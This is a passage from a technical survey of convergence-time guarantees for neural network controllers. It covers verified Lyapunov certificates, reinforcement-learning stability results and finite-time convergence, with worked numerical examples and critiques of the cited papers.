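Training only has to make V decrease, because the formula for V ensures that it is positive. Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function xᵀMx, where M is a positive definite matrix, or |φ(x) − φ(0)| plus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Mx, where φ is a neural network.

Training alternates between two steps. First, gradient ascent moves random states in the box towards larger violations of the condition. The algorithm then adjusts the policy and V to reduce the violations at all the states found so far, and an extra term in the objective favours a larger region. Earlier methods used a slow exact solver to find each batch of counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the faster gradient search is good enough for training, so their verifier only has to run at the end.

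Verification is still necessary because a search that finds no violations has tried only finitely many states. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, works on whole boxes of states. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and passes these through the networks and the equations of motion to get a guaranteed bound on the violation anywhere in the box. If the bound is too loose to show whether the box contains a violation, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

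A cruder version of the calculation shows why splitting helps. Take x(next) = 0.9x and V = x², and consider the states between 0.5 and 1. V(next) is at most 0.81 and V(now) is at least 0.25, so these two bounds don't prove a decrease, even though V falls by 19 percent in one step from every state. Between 0.95 and 1, the bounds are 0.81 and 0.9025, which do prove a decrease. Boxes closer to zero have to be proportionally smaller, so no finite number of them reaches zero. Many verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target.

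### From a decay rate to a time

Applying the inequality n times gives V(n) ≤ (1 − κ)^n V(0). V therefore falls by a factor R within

n = ln R / (−ln(1 − κ)) steps,

rounded up. For a hundredfold fall this gives:

| κ | Steps | Time at 0.05 s per step | Time at 0.01 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 2.2 s | 0.44 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 23 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 230 s | 46 s |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 38 min | 7.7 min |

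The step lengths come from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which follows earlier work in using 0.05 seconds for most systems and 0.01 seconds for the quadrotor and for controllers that don't measure the full state. Neither this paper nor the one by Yang and colleagues gives the κ used in its experiments, so readers can't calculate the certified times from the papers. The only value in either paper is κ = 0.1, in the example with the square. In that example, V actually falls by 19 percent per step and takes 22 steps to shrink a hundredfold, half the certified 44.

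The guarantee is the discrete version of the exponential condition V′ ≤ −cV, where c is −ln(1 − κ) divided by the step length. With κ = 0.001 and steps of 0.05 seconds, c is 0.02 per second. Like the exponential condition, the guarantee gives no time by which the state reaches the equilibrium exactly.

### From V to distance

An engineer wants to know how far the state is from the target, and a hundredfold fall in V may mean much less than a hundredfold fall in distance. The conversion works as in continuous time. With V between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|²,

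|x(n)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) · |x(0)| · (1 − κ)^(n/2).

For a general neural network, finding c₁ and c₂ takes a separate calculation. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use a network whose structure determines both constants. Their V is half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν, so c₁ = μ²/2, c₂ = ν²/2, and √(c₂/c₁) = ν/μ.

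In their main experiments μ is 0.5 and ν is 2, so the ratio is 4. A hundredfold fall in V therefore guarantees only that the distance is at most 40 percent of its initial value. To guarantee 1 percent, V has to fall by a factor of 160,000. Under a certificate with κ = 0.001, that could take up to 11,977 steps, or about ten minutes at 0.05 seconds per step.

A smaller ratio also helped them verify larger regions. For an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to balance upright, they fixed μ at 0.5 and trained one controller for each of several values of ν. The final certified area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32. They warn that if the bounds are too tight, the network may be unable to represent any valid V.

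The network version of V in Yang and colleagues grows in proportion to the distance |x| rather than its square. It is at least m|x|, where m is the smallest eigenvalue of M, so the distance is at most V/m. A hundredfold fall in V therefore lowers this limit a hundredfold.

### The price of a larger κ

For a given policy and V, raising κ can only shrink the region that a verifier can certify. The inequality becomes harder to satisfy at every state except the target, and ρ must be lowered until the region excludes every state where it fails. The first states to fail tend to be those where the actuator is barely strong enough.

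A one-variable system shows how much is at stake. Let

x(next) = x + 0.05(x + u),

with u = −11x, cut off at −1 and +1. The state tends to run away from zero, and beyond |x| = 1 the actuator is too weak to bring it back. From anywhere closer it converges, but just inside the limit the net pull is tiny. With V = x² and steps of 0.05 seconds, one can work out the largest region for each κ, the certified time for a hundredfold fall in V, and the time that the system really takes from the edge of that region:

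| κ | Region certified | Certified time | Actual time from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.99 to 0.99 | 230 s | 4.7 s |
| 0.01 | −0.91 to 0.91 | 23 s | 2.4 s |
| 0.1 | −0.49 to 0.49 | 2.2 s | 0.7 s |

Raising κ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the certified time a hundred times shorter and halves the region. That may be a good trade with one variable, but with six, halving the region along every axis removes 98 percent of its volume.

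A larger κ also makes verification slower. For x(next) = 0.9x, the crude interval calculation needs 44 boxes to cover the states from 0.01 to 1 when κ is 0.001, 88 boxes when κ is 0.1 and 751 when κ is 0.18. At 0.19, the true rate, no finite number of boxes is enough. Papers on neural Lyapunov control compare methods by region size and verification time, and any positive κ proves convergence, so researchers have little reason to choose a large one.

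The certified times in the table are loose mostly because they apply the worst rate in the region everywhere. At κ = 0.001 the certified time is about 50 times the actual one, because the system is that slow only near the edge. A verifier could instead prove several rates on nested regions. Starting from 0.99, the one-variable system needs at most 172 steps at κ = 0.001 to get within 0.91, then 122 steps at κ = 0.01 to get within 0.49, and 31 steps at κ = 0.1 for the rest. The total is 325 steps, or 16 seconds instead of 230, and the guarantee still covers the full region, though it requires three verification runs instead of one.

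### Faster verification and larger regions

Yang and colleagues verified a pendulum controller in 33 seconds and a quadrotor controller with six state variables in 1.1 hours. Their hardest case, a quadrotor with output feedback, took 8.9 hours. Its controller receives lidar distances and another network estimates the state from them, so V has to cover four state variables and four estimation errors.

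Shi and colleagues shortened this by bringing the verifier's calculation into training. Training on counterexamples reduces violations at single states, which does little to make the bounds over whole boxes tight. Their method divides the region of interest into boxes from the start, computes a guaranteed bound for each one, and trains the networks to lower the bounds. It splits any box that still fails. Both papers use the same verifier, and region sizes are volumes in the units of each system's state:

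| System | Yang and colleagues: time, region | Shi and colleagues: time, region |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limits | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 |
| Quadrotor | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The region in the last row is 164 times larger than before, but it still fills only about 0.1 percent of the box that the training covered. The 0.8-hour verification time depends on giving the verifier the smaller boxes produced during training. There were 20 million of these by the end of training, and 94 percent needed no further splitting. When the verifier started from the undivided box instead, it hadn't finished after 12 hours. Including training, which took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, the total time fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8.

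These gains don't shorten the guaranteed time, since the condition on V is the same, but one could trade them for a larger κ.

### Proofs of decrease without a rate

Several recent methods verify only that V decreases, which does not determine how long convergence takes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, work in continuous time and prove that V′ < 0 in the band where V lies between c₁ and c₂. Their theorem states that every trajectory starting in the band enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time, but it gives no explicit bound on that time.

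The theorem is slightly too strong as written. It requires V′ < 0 only where V is above c₁, so V could approach c₁ ever more slowly and never reach it. For example, with V = x² and c₁ = 0.01, the system x′ = −x(x − 0.1)² starting from x = 1 approaches x = 0.1 but never gets there. Requiring V′ < 0 at V = c₁ as well repairs the proof, because V′ then stays below some negative number −m wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and the trajectory enters the inner set within (c₂ − c₁)/m seconds.

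A successful verification already contains a value for m. Branch-and-bound ends with a finite list of boxes, and it has a negative upper bound on V′ for each box it settles by proving a decrease. The bound closest to zero gives −m. This value would probably be pessimistic, since the verifier stops splitting a box as soon as its bound is negative, but it would replace "in finite time" with a numerical time bound for almost no extra computation.

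The training method of Li and colleagues has another link to time. It steers V towards a function from the work of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov,

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|^p dt),

where the integral runs along the whole future trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. W is zero at the target and tends to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, which tells the algorithm where to look for training states. A state that stays far from the target for a long time has a large integral. If a verifier proved W′ ≤ −a(1 − W²)|x|^p, then the total time that a trajectory spends farther than r from the target would be at most artanh(W(x(0)))/(a·r^p). The learned V only approximates W, and the verifier checks only the sign of V′, so the published certificates don't include this bound.

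The regions are much larger than before. For a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, the average volume was 306, against 0.93 for the method of Shi and colleagues. But training now handles larger systems than verification does. Verification took about 4 seconds for systems with two variables and 21 hours for the cart. For three systems with six variables, Li and colleagues checked the decrease only by searching for counterexamples, and for a 12-variable drone they simulated more than a million trajectories, all of which converged. These four systems have no certified decrease from which to derive a convergence time.

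Ledesma Martin and Pauli also certify a decrease in V without specifying a rate, in discrete time and outside a small neighbourhood of the target. Their verifier divides the region into cells and computes an upper bound on the change in V over one step for each cell. If the bound closest to zero is −d, a trajectory that starts with V = v must enter the neighbourhood within v/d steps. The trajectory might leave again, because the proof doesn't cover what happens inside the neighbourhood.

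The structured V gave the largest certified areas on the pendulum, averaging 821 with verification extended beyond the training region, against 324 for a plain quadratic V. For a vehicle following a path, the quadratic V gave the larger area, 56 against 24.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) verify a Lyapunov function V that is a network of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the state space into polyhedra, and on each of them V is affine (a linear function plus a constant). Their program lists the polyhedra more than 150 times faster than competing tools and checks each one separately. Since the slope of V is constant on each polyhedron, the only nonlinearity in V′ comes from the system's dynamics. The excluded neighbourhood of the target has a radius of only 10⁻⁶, two to four orders of magnitude smaller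 than in competing verifiers. They prove that checking whether V decreases is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Their theory also assumes that the closed loop is continuously differentiable, which rules out most policies that themselves use ReLU units.

The program certifies the sign of V′, but it could certify a rate with a small change. To prove V′ ≤ −cV, it would bound V′ + cV instead of V′, which adds only an affine term on each polyhedron. Converting a bound on V into one on distance from the target is also easy, because the program already lists the corners of every polyhedron. V minus m times the distance is concave on each polyhedron, so its lowest value is at a corner. If V is at least m times the distance at every corner, it is therefore at least m times the distance everywhere.

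### Certified and simulated settling times

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give both a formula for the certified time and settling times from simulation. Their controllers must cope with any disturbance up to a known size, so they require V′ ≤ −ω(x) only outside a small ball around the target, where ω is a positive function that the designer chooses. Let k be the smallest value of ω in the certified region outside the ball, and v₀ an upper limit for V in the ball. V then falls to v₀ within

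T = (V(x(0)) − v₀)/k.

For a pendulum, the certified region is the set where V ≤ 1.19, so T is less than 1.19/k. The bound is about 10 seconds for k = 0.12 and about two minutes for k = 0.01.

Wei and colleagues simulated this pendulum from 200 states on the edge of the region. On average, it came within 0.05 of upright, and stayed there, after 9.65 seconds. From the same states, a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linearised system, took 11.38 seconds, and an earlier neural controller took 8.45. The earlier neural controller was faster than the new one even though its certified region covered 29 percent of the state space considered, against 72 percent for the new one.

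The formula covers the slowest trajectory under the worst allowed disturbance, whereas the simulated 9.65 seconds is an average under one particular disturbance. The simulated time also includes the approach from 0.3, the radius of the ball, to 0.05. The certificate doesn't prove that V decreases inside the ball, so this part of the approach has no certified time for any value of k.

The 9.65 seconds gives an idea of a useful κ. To guarantee that V falls a hundredfold within that time, at 0.05 seconds per step, a discrete-time certificate needs a κ of about 0.024. With κ = 0.001, the guaranteed time is 24 times as long.

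## Why do controllers trained by reinforcement learning usually lack a time bound?

The certificates in the previous section need a model of the system and few enough state variables for a verifier to handle. Engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because they have neither. Its usual objective, the expected discounted reward, does not include a deadline. The resulting policy may still converge quickly, but proving that it does is difficult for several separate reasons.

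### Discounting

In the example of Long and colleagues, the optimal policy failed to stabilise the system only at discount factors of 1/3 or less, but a higher price on control effort raises this threshold. Take

x(next) = 1.2x + u, with cost x² + 10u² at each step and γ = 0.5.

Left alone, the state grows by 20 percent per step. The lowest achievable discounted cost has the form Px², and the best action minimises the present cost plus half the cost from the next state:

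x² + 10u² + 0.5P(1.2x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx with K = 0.6P/(10 + 0.5P). Substituting this gives 0.5P² + 2.3P − 10 = 0, so P is about 2.73 and K about 0.144. The closed loop is x(next) = 1.056x, so the state doubles about every 13 steps.

The total cost stays finite because x² grows by only 11.5 percent per step while its weight halves. A stabilising gain of 0.482, which shrinks the state by 28 percent per step, would cost 4.48x², more than the 3.57x² cost of applying no control.

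That gain of 0.482 is the optimal one for γ = 0.99. Solving the same equations for other discount factors gives:

| γ | Next state under the optimal policy | Steps to shrink a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.056x | never |
| 0.588 | 1.000x | never |
| 0.6 | 0.992x | 562 |
| 0.7 | 0.919x | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.774x | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.718x | 14 |

Just above the threshold the policy is stable but very slow, so knowing that γ is high enough for stability says little about time.

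A discount factor close enough to 1 does restore stability under fairly general conditions. Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for rewards of the form R − xᵀQx, where R is a constant and Q a positive definite matrix. Let L(x) be the amount by which the best achievable discounted reward from x falls short of its maximum, R/(1−γ). They assume that an optimal policy exists and that L(x) ≤ a|x|², with the same constant a for every γ. The second assumption holds, for instance, if from every state some sequence of actions makes the cost decay exponentially. Since L(x) = xᵀQx + γL(next), it follows that

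L(next) − L(x) ≤ −(q − a(1−γ)/γ)|x|²,

where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The right-hand side is negative whenever γ > a/(a + q). L is then a Lyapunov function, and the state converges exponentially.

The argument also works when actions carry a penalty. In the example, a is 6.86 and q is 1, so the argument guarantees stability for γ above 0.873, although the true threshold is 0.588. It also gives a time bound, which at γ = 0.99 guarantees that the state shrinks a hundredfold within 77 steps, but this actually takes 14.

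So an exactly optimal policy can have a time bound despite discounting. But the bound depends on a, which isn't available to an algorithm without a model of the system, and it doesn't apply to the imperfect policy that training produces.

### Errors near the target

A neural network only approximates the optimal policy. Quartz and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, then for every radius Δ there are an error ε and a number of steps N such that any network within ε of the optimal policy keeps the state within Δ of the target after N steps. This property is called practical stability, and they conclude that reinforcement learning typically guarantees nothing stronger. Their theorem doesn't show that a trained policy must fail to converge, although it could.

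Suppose that a network approximates the policy u = −0.482x from the example with an error of at most 0.01. If the error is a constant +0.01, the state comes to rest at 0.035. If the network instead outputs zero whenever |x| is below 0.02, which the error limit also allows, a small positive state grows by 20 percent per step until it passes 0.02, and the policy then pushes it back to about 0.015. This cycle repeats forever, with the state between 0.014 and 0.024. In both cases the time needed to settle within 0.01 of the target is infinite, although the approach from far away looks as fast as before.

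Removing such errors barely reduces the cost that training minimizes. At γ = 0.99, resting at 0.035 forever has a total discounted cost of 0.18, less than 3 percent of the cost of a single recovery from x = 1.

For a given tolerance Δ, the theorem guarantees arrival within N steps, but it doesn't give a value for N. It is also impossible to measure how far a network is from an optimal policy, because the optimal policy is unknown.

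Asymptotic stability requires an error that shrinks with the distance from the target. Quartz and colleagues show that an error of at most η|x| preserves stability if η is small enough, which in the example means below 0.28. They therefore train the policy to have the right slope near the target. When the state is close to the target during training, the algorithm records how the system responds, first to zero action and then to nonzero actions. It fits a linear model to these data and uses the model to compute the gain of a linear-quadratic regulator. An extra term in the training loss moves the policy's slope towards this gain and its output at the target towards zero. After training, the algorithm subtracts any output that remains at the target.

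They prove that the method converges to an asymptotically stabilising policy if the estimated gain becomes as accurate as necessary and the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), gets arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. They acknowledge that the convergence of SAC for continuous states is still an open problem. In four simulated environments, SAC reached a small neighbourhood of the target and stayed there, while only the new method converged to the target itself. For low-dimensional systems such as the pendulum, they also verified asymptotic stability with an automated solver.

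The remedy removes the offset, but it doesn't supply a number of steps. (Nor does it give exact arrival, which a smooth policy rules out for an ordinary system.)

### States that no trial run visited

Without a model, one can test a Lyapunov condition only on transitions that have occurred. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* that a full check would mean trying every possible pair of consecutive states.

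Test runs do support a statistical claim about settling time. If 100 runs from random starting states all settle within 5 seconds, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 3 percent of such runs would take longer. With a million successful runs, that limit falls to three in a million. The calculation requires no Lyapunov function or knowledge of the dynamics.

But the statement concerns a randomly chosen start, and the bad starts may be clustered together. Suppose a policy fails everywhere in a box half as wide as the whole region along each of six state variables. The box fills only 1.6 percent of the volume, and there is a 21 percent chance that 100 random starts all miss it. A system that regularly starts in that box would fail every time it starts there.

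Expected reward also hides such regions, because it averages over starting states. A policy that converges quickly from most starting states but fails from a few can score higher than one that is slow but reliable.

### Conditions on averages

In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) report that research on these functions in reinforcement learning has moved from model-based to model-free methods since about 2017. Barrier functions certify that a system stays out of unsafe states. They say the open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether a certificate remains valid when a network only approximates it, or when the system enters states unlike those in training.

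One way to avoid checking every state is to check an average. Han and colleagues use the squared distance from the target, capped at some maximum C, which they call c(s). They learn a function L that lies between α₁c and α₂c, and require that

the average of L(next) − L(s) + α₃c(s) be at most 0,

where the average runs over the states that the closed loop visits in the long run. If this holds, the system is mean-square stable, which means that the expected squared distance tends to zero as time goes to infinity. Their new theorem aims to replace the infinite data that this average requires with M runs of T steps. If the sampled average is sufficiently negative and T is large enough, the system is mean-square stable with a probability that tends to 1 as M and T grow.

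The probability is that the state ever converges, so even a probability of 1 would not bound how long convergence takes. L also matters less than it appears to, because in the long run the averages of L(next) and L(s) are equal and cancel, leaving only the requirement that the average distance be zero.

With finite data, the same cancellation leaves only the first and last values of L from each run, so the sampled average can't be lower than −α₂C/T. The paper's estimate of the error from stopping after T steps is 2C(α₂ + α₃)/T^(1−g), where g is a constant between 0 and 1. This is always larger than α₂C/T, so the sampled average can never be negative enough to outweigh it, and the guarantee can't certify anything without a sharper error estimate.

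The estimate also assumes that the distribution of states converges to its limit in a strict sense, in which a state at 0.0001 is as different from the target of 0 as a state at 1. A controller that approaches the target without ever reaching it doesn't satisfy this assumption. L-REINFORCE, the algorithm derived from the theorem, stabilised a simulated cart balancing a pole better than its baseline did.

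*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) applies a similar average condition to a more ambitious goal. Its algorithm, ALAC, is meant to bring the state to equilibrium "within an optimal time" and keep it there. The formal problem is to minimise the expected discounted cost, subject to the expected cost at time t tending to zero as t grows. ALAC tightens the Lyapunov constraint as the policy learns to meet it.

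A lower discounted cost doesn't always mean faster convergence, as the argument for "optimal time" assumes. A trajectory that starts at distance 1, stays at 0.1 for the next 50 steps and then reaches zero has a total squared distance of 1.5. One that stays at 1 for three steps and then reaches zero has a total of 3, although it arrives 48 steps earlier. A cost on actions can make this worse. In the linear example with γ = 0.5, the discounted cost of stabilising gains up to 0.482 falls as convergence slows, so the constrained problem favours policies that barely converge.

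The paper proves stability only in the limit. An appendix compares the constraint to a lemma on finite-time tracking. Under this lemma, a quantity W reaches a reference R in finite time if W′ ≤ −k(W − R) and R′ is bounded above. The linear system x′ = −x is a counterexample, because it meets these conditions with W = x, R = 0 and k = 1 but never reaches zero.

The experiments measure accumulated cost and constraint violations, which are at best indirect evidence about settling time. ALAC had the lowest cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks. In one of those seven, a two-legged runner has to hold a set speed. ALAC's cost there was 1.7, compared with 16.6 for the version of SAC without a stability condition. An older Lyapunov method, LAC, reached 1.8 on the same task after the experimenters tightened one of its constants. SAC without a stability condition did best on the task with the cart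 and pole.

### Lyapunov terms in the training objective

*DexCatch* (2023) puts the finite-time inequality itself into training. Its task is for one simulated robot hand to throw an object and for another to catch it. The method extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected. *DexCatch* adds a second advantage,

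min(kV^a, −V′), with a = 0.7 and k rising from 0.1 to 1 during training,

where V is another learned network. This term rewards the policy for making V fall, up to the speed that the inequality V′ ≤ −kV^a requires and no further.

If the inequality held everywhere, V would reach zero within V(0)^0.3/(0.3k), or 3.3 seconds for V(0) = 1 and k = 1. But the term is only one of three in a weighted sum, so the policy can violate the inequality wherever that earns more reward, and the paper doesn't check how often this happens. V also may not measure anything. Its training loss penalises negative values, increases along the sampled trajectories and a nonzero value at the origin. A function that is zero everywhere avoids all three penalties, and the formula then gives a settling time of zero.

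The term did help as a training signal on the hardest task, with both hands upright, where it clearly improved on plain PPO, but it made little difference on the easiest. On the hardest task, the complete method succeeded in 60 percent of trials with the objects used in training and 68 percent with new ones. On the easiest, the rates were 89 and 80 percent, respectively. Success meant a total reward above a threshold, so these rates don't measure how quickly the hand brought the object to rest.

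Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, aim for exponential stability instead, and report convergence in steps. They look for a V that lies between |x|² and 2|x|² and falls by at least 15 percent per step. From these constants it would follow that

|x(k)| ≤ √2 · 0.85^(k/2) · |x(0)|.

The algorithm cuts its experience into stretches of up to 20 steps and gives each later state in a stretch an "exponential stability label" of +1 if its distance satisfies this bound relative to the first state, and −1 if it doesn't. It trains V to fall by the required amount where the label is +1 and by less than that where it is −1. Because of the factor √2, a state no closer than the first still gets +1 during the first four steps. An extra advantage term favours actions that make V fall faster than required.

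The table gives the share of 100 random starts from which each policy came within 0.01 of the target, and the average number of steps to get there. Each policy is the best of five training runs. LAC and POLYC are earlier Lyapunov-based methods.

| System | MSACL | SAC | PPO | LAC | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100%, 59 | 100%, 68 | 100%, 111 | 100%, 169 | 100%, 66 |
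| Pendulum | 98%, 43 | 74%, 42 | 0% | 78%, 112 | 69%, 45 |
| Ducted fan | 100%, 69 | 95%, 89 | 94%, 113 | 100%, 102 | 100%, 131 |
| Two-link arm | 100%, 42 | 67%, 37 | 48%, 47 | 100%, 93 | 60%, 40 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100%, 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest improvement is in how often the policies reach the target. The average times exclude runs that never reached it, so a policy that fails from difficult starts looks faster than it is. On the two-link arm, SAC looks faster than MSACL, but it failed from a third of the starts.

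The step counts also measure only the time to first entry into the target region, which the state can later leave. The MSACL quadrotor first came within 0.01 after 50 steps on average, but spent only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps there. Many of those runs therefore hadn't settled at step 50, and some may not have settled at all.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing stability by design. Their proof, however, covers any V that meets the conditions at every state, and training only penalises violations on sampled data. The ducted fan shows the difference. Its starting states are at most 1.22 from the target, so the bound above would bring it within 0.01 after at most 64 steps. The trained policy took 69 on average. (They also call a decrease of 12.5 percent per step acceptable, which would allow 78.)

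The length of the stretches affects the results considerably. With single steps, which leave nothing for the Lyapunov terms to compare, the quadrotor policy never came within 0.2 of its path. With ten steps it always came within 0.2 but never within 0.01, and with 15 or 20 it always came within 0.01. The ducted fan did worse with 20 steps than with ten, arriving from 95 percent of starts instead of all of them.

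### Rewards built from a known Lyapunov function

The most explicit convergence rate comes from a method that doesn't learn V at all. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a control Lyapunov function. This is a V for which, at every state in some region, an available action makes V fall by at least a chosen fraction λ in one step. They then train with the cost

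βV(x) + ρ · max(0, V(next) − V(x) + λV(x)).

The first part penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises too slow a decrease in V. The policy may still let V fall more slowly for a while if that reduces the total penalty in the long run.

Let J(x) be the lowest achievable discounted cost. A controller that always makes V fall by the fraction λ pays no penalty, and its total cost is at most βV/(1 − γ(1−λ)), so J can't be higher than that. The present cost is at least βV, and therefore at least (1 − γ(1−λ))J. Subtracting it from J leaves γJ(next), which gives

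J(next) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x).

The discount factor γ cancels out, so the optimal policy converges at the chosen rate for any γ. The linear example was unstable because its cost function penalized actions, which this one does not do.

In practice, engineers usually add one, and Olkin and colleagues also analyse a version with an action penalty and a reward of the form exp(−V/σ²). A condition on γ then returns. Let r be the ratio between the lower and upper constants that relate cost to V. It is below 1, and it shrinks as the region or the action penalty grows. The guaranteed factor per step is

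(1 − r(1 − γ(1−λ)))/γ,

and it has to be below 1. With λ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, J falls by at least 4.5 percent per step at γ = 0.99, instead of 10 percent. At γ = 0.9 there is no guarantee.

These rates give time bounds, but the bounds are no better than the one the designer already had. The proof assumes a controller that makes V fall by the fraction λ at every step. If V = |x|² and λ = 0.1, that controller shrinks the distance a hundredfold within 88 steps. The proved bound for the same reduction is 109 steps for the optimal policy under the simpler cost with γ = 0.99. The learned policy may well be faster or use less effort, but the theorem doesn't guarantee either.

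The results above concern the optimal policy. Olkin and colleagues prove that if a trained policy's actions differ from the optimal ones by a bounded amount, the system converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the target, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the bound. They trained a policy with PPO for the double integrator, the same system as the frictionless cart, and found that it satisfied the theoretical bound from all 2,000 starting states they sampled. They also trained a policy that took the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from standing still to a stable walking cycle. The theory doesn't yet cover that case, because the robot's target is a repeating motion rather than a point, and its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands.

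## Can a neural network controller reach its target exactly in finite time?

Even perfect training can't make a standard neural network bring an ordinary system exactly to its target in finite time. Suppose that near the equilibrium the closed loop x′ = f(x) is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Since f(0) = 0, it follows that |f(x)| ≤ L|x|, and therefore

(|x|²)′ = 2x·f(x) ≥ −2L|x|².

So |x|²e^(2Lt) never decreases, which means that

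|x(t)| ≥ |x(0)|e^(−Lt).

The right-hand side is positive at every finite time. A trajectory that starts farther out must first enter the neighbourhood where the Lipschitz condition holds, and the same bound applies from then on.

Bhat and Bernstein explain why a Lipschitz closed loop cannot reach its equilibrium at zero in finite time from any other state. If it could reach zero and stay there, a system now at zero could have arrived a second ago or an hour ago. But each state in a Lipschitz closed loop has only one possible history, so a system at the equilibrium must always have been there.

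Standard networks are Lipschitz because each layer is. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU and tanh units have slopes of at most 1, so the product of the norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the system's rate of change varies by at most a per unit of state and b per unit of action, and the network has constant ℓ, then the closed-loop system's Lipschitz constant L is at most a + bℓ. Training changes ℓ, but ℓ stays finite.

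The argument holds only if the system is Lipschitz too. A system with dry friction isn't, because the friction force jumps when the direction of motion changes. Dry friction stops a sliding block in finite time without any controller, though not necessarily at the target.

### What the bound leaves open

A Lipschitz controller can still get close quickly. The bound only sets a minimum time for reaching a tolerance ε:

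t ≥ (1/L) ln(|x(0)|/ε).

With L = 5, the state needs at least 0.92 seconds to go from 1 to 0.01. This matters for designs such as Wei and colleagues', which fix a network's Lipschitz constant in advance to make it robust. A small constant limits how strongly the controller reacts to measurement errors, but also how fast it can move the state toward the target.

Neural Lyapunov control with ReLU networks can aim to reach a small ball around the target instead of the exact target point. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) defines ε-stability this way and proves that a trajectory starting in the certified region enters the ball in a finite number of steps.

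In discrete time even exact arrival is possible. Consider the frictionless cart again, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and unit mass, and suppose that the controller measures the state every h seconds and holds its force u constant in between. Then

x₁(next) = x₁ + hx₂ + (h²/2)u
x₂(next) = x₂ + hu.

The controller

u = −x₁/h² − 3x₂/(2h)

brings the cart to rest at the origin in two steps from any starting state. With h = 0.1, a cart at rest at position 1 gets a force of −100, which takes it to position 0.5 with velocity −10. The next force is +100, and it brings both to zero. Control theorists call such a controller deadbeat. This one is linear, and since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), a network with two ReLU units can represent it exactly.

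The continuous-time bound doesn't apply, because between samples the force depends on an old measurement and doesn't fade as the state approaches zero. The drawback is that reaching the target in 2h seconds takes a large force. From rest at position 1, the first force is 1/h², or 10,000 when h = 0.01.

Exact arrival also requires the motor's strength and the controller's gains to be exactly right. If the motor is 1 percent stronger than the controller assumes, the state no longer reaches zero but eventually shrinks to about 11 percent of its previous size at each step. With a 10 percent error, it shrinks only to 43 percent. Errors of the same size in a trained network's two gains have the same effect, so training is unlikely to produce a true deadbeat controller, although it may well produce a fast one. For nonlinear systems, *Deadbeat control* (2011) gives a construction based on sets of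 states and derives controllers for two academic examples.

### Fractional powers and signs

In continuous time, one way round the obstruction is to make the network itself non-Lipschitz at the target. Take x′ = u and a standard network N that is zero at the target, has the same sign as x and satisfies |N(x)| ≥ m|x|. If the output layer turns N into

u = −sgn(N)|N|^(1/2),

then |x|′ ≤ −√m·|x|^(1/2), and the state arrives within 2√(|x(0)|/m) seconds. The guarantee requires N to vanish exactly at the target. If it vanishes at 0.01 instead, the state arrives at 0.01 in finite time and stays there.

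With more than one state variable, changing the output layer may not be enough. For the cart, let N = x₁ + x₂ and u = −sgn(N). Near the origin, the controller drives N to zero in finite time and holds it there. But when N is zero, the velocity equals minus the position, so x₁′ = −x₁ and the cart approaches the origin only exponentially.

Giving the network fractional powers of the state as inputs helps. Bhat and Bernstein's finite-time controller for the cart, for example, is minus the sum of the signed square root of the velocity and the signed cube root of the position. A ReLU network that receives those two roots instead of the raw state can represent this controller exactly.

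Zeroing neural networks use non-Lipschitz activation functions for the same purpose. They are systems of differential equations for solving problems whose data change over time. The designer defines an error e and makes it follow e′ = −γΨ(e), where γ is a gain and Ψ the activation function. *A Review on Zeroing Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes designs that add a fractional power to this equation from designs that put it inside Ψ. *A Predefined-Time Convergent and Noise-Tolerant Zeroing Neural Network Model* (2024) lists several choices of Ψ with the type of convergence each gives. Integrating the equation for γ = 1 and r = 1/2 gives the settling times:

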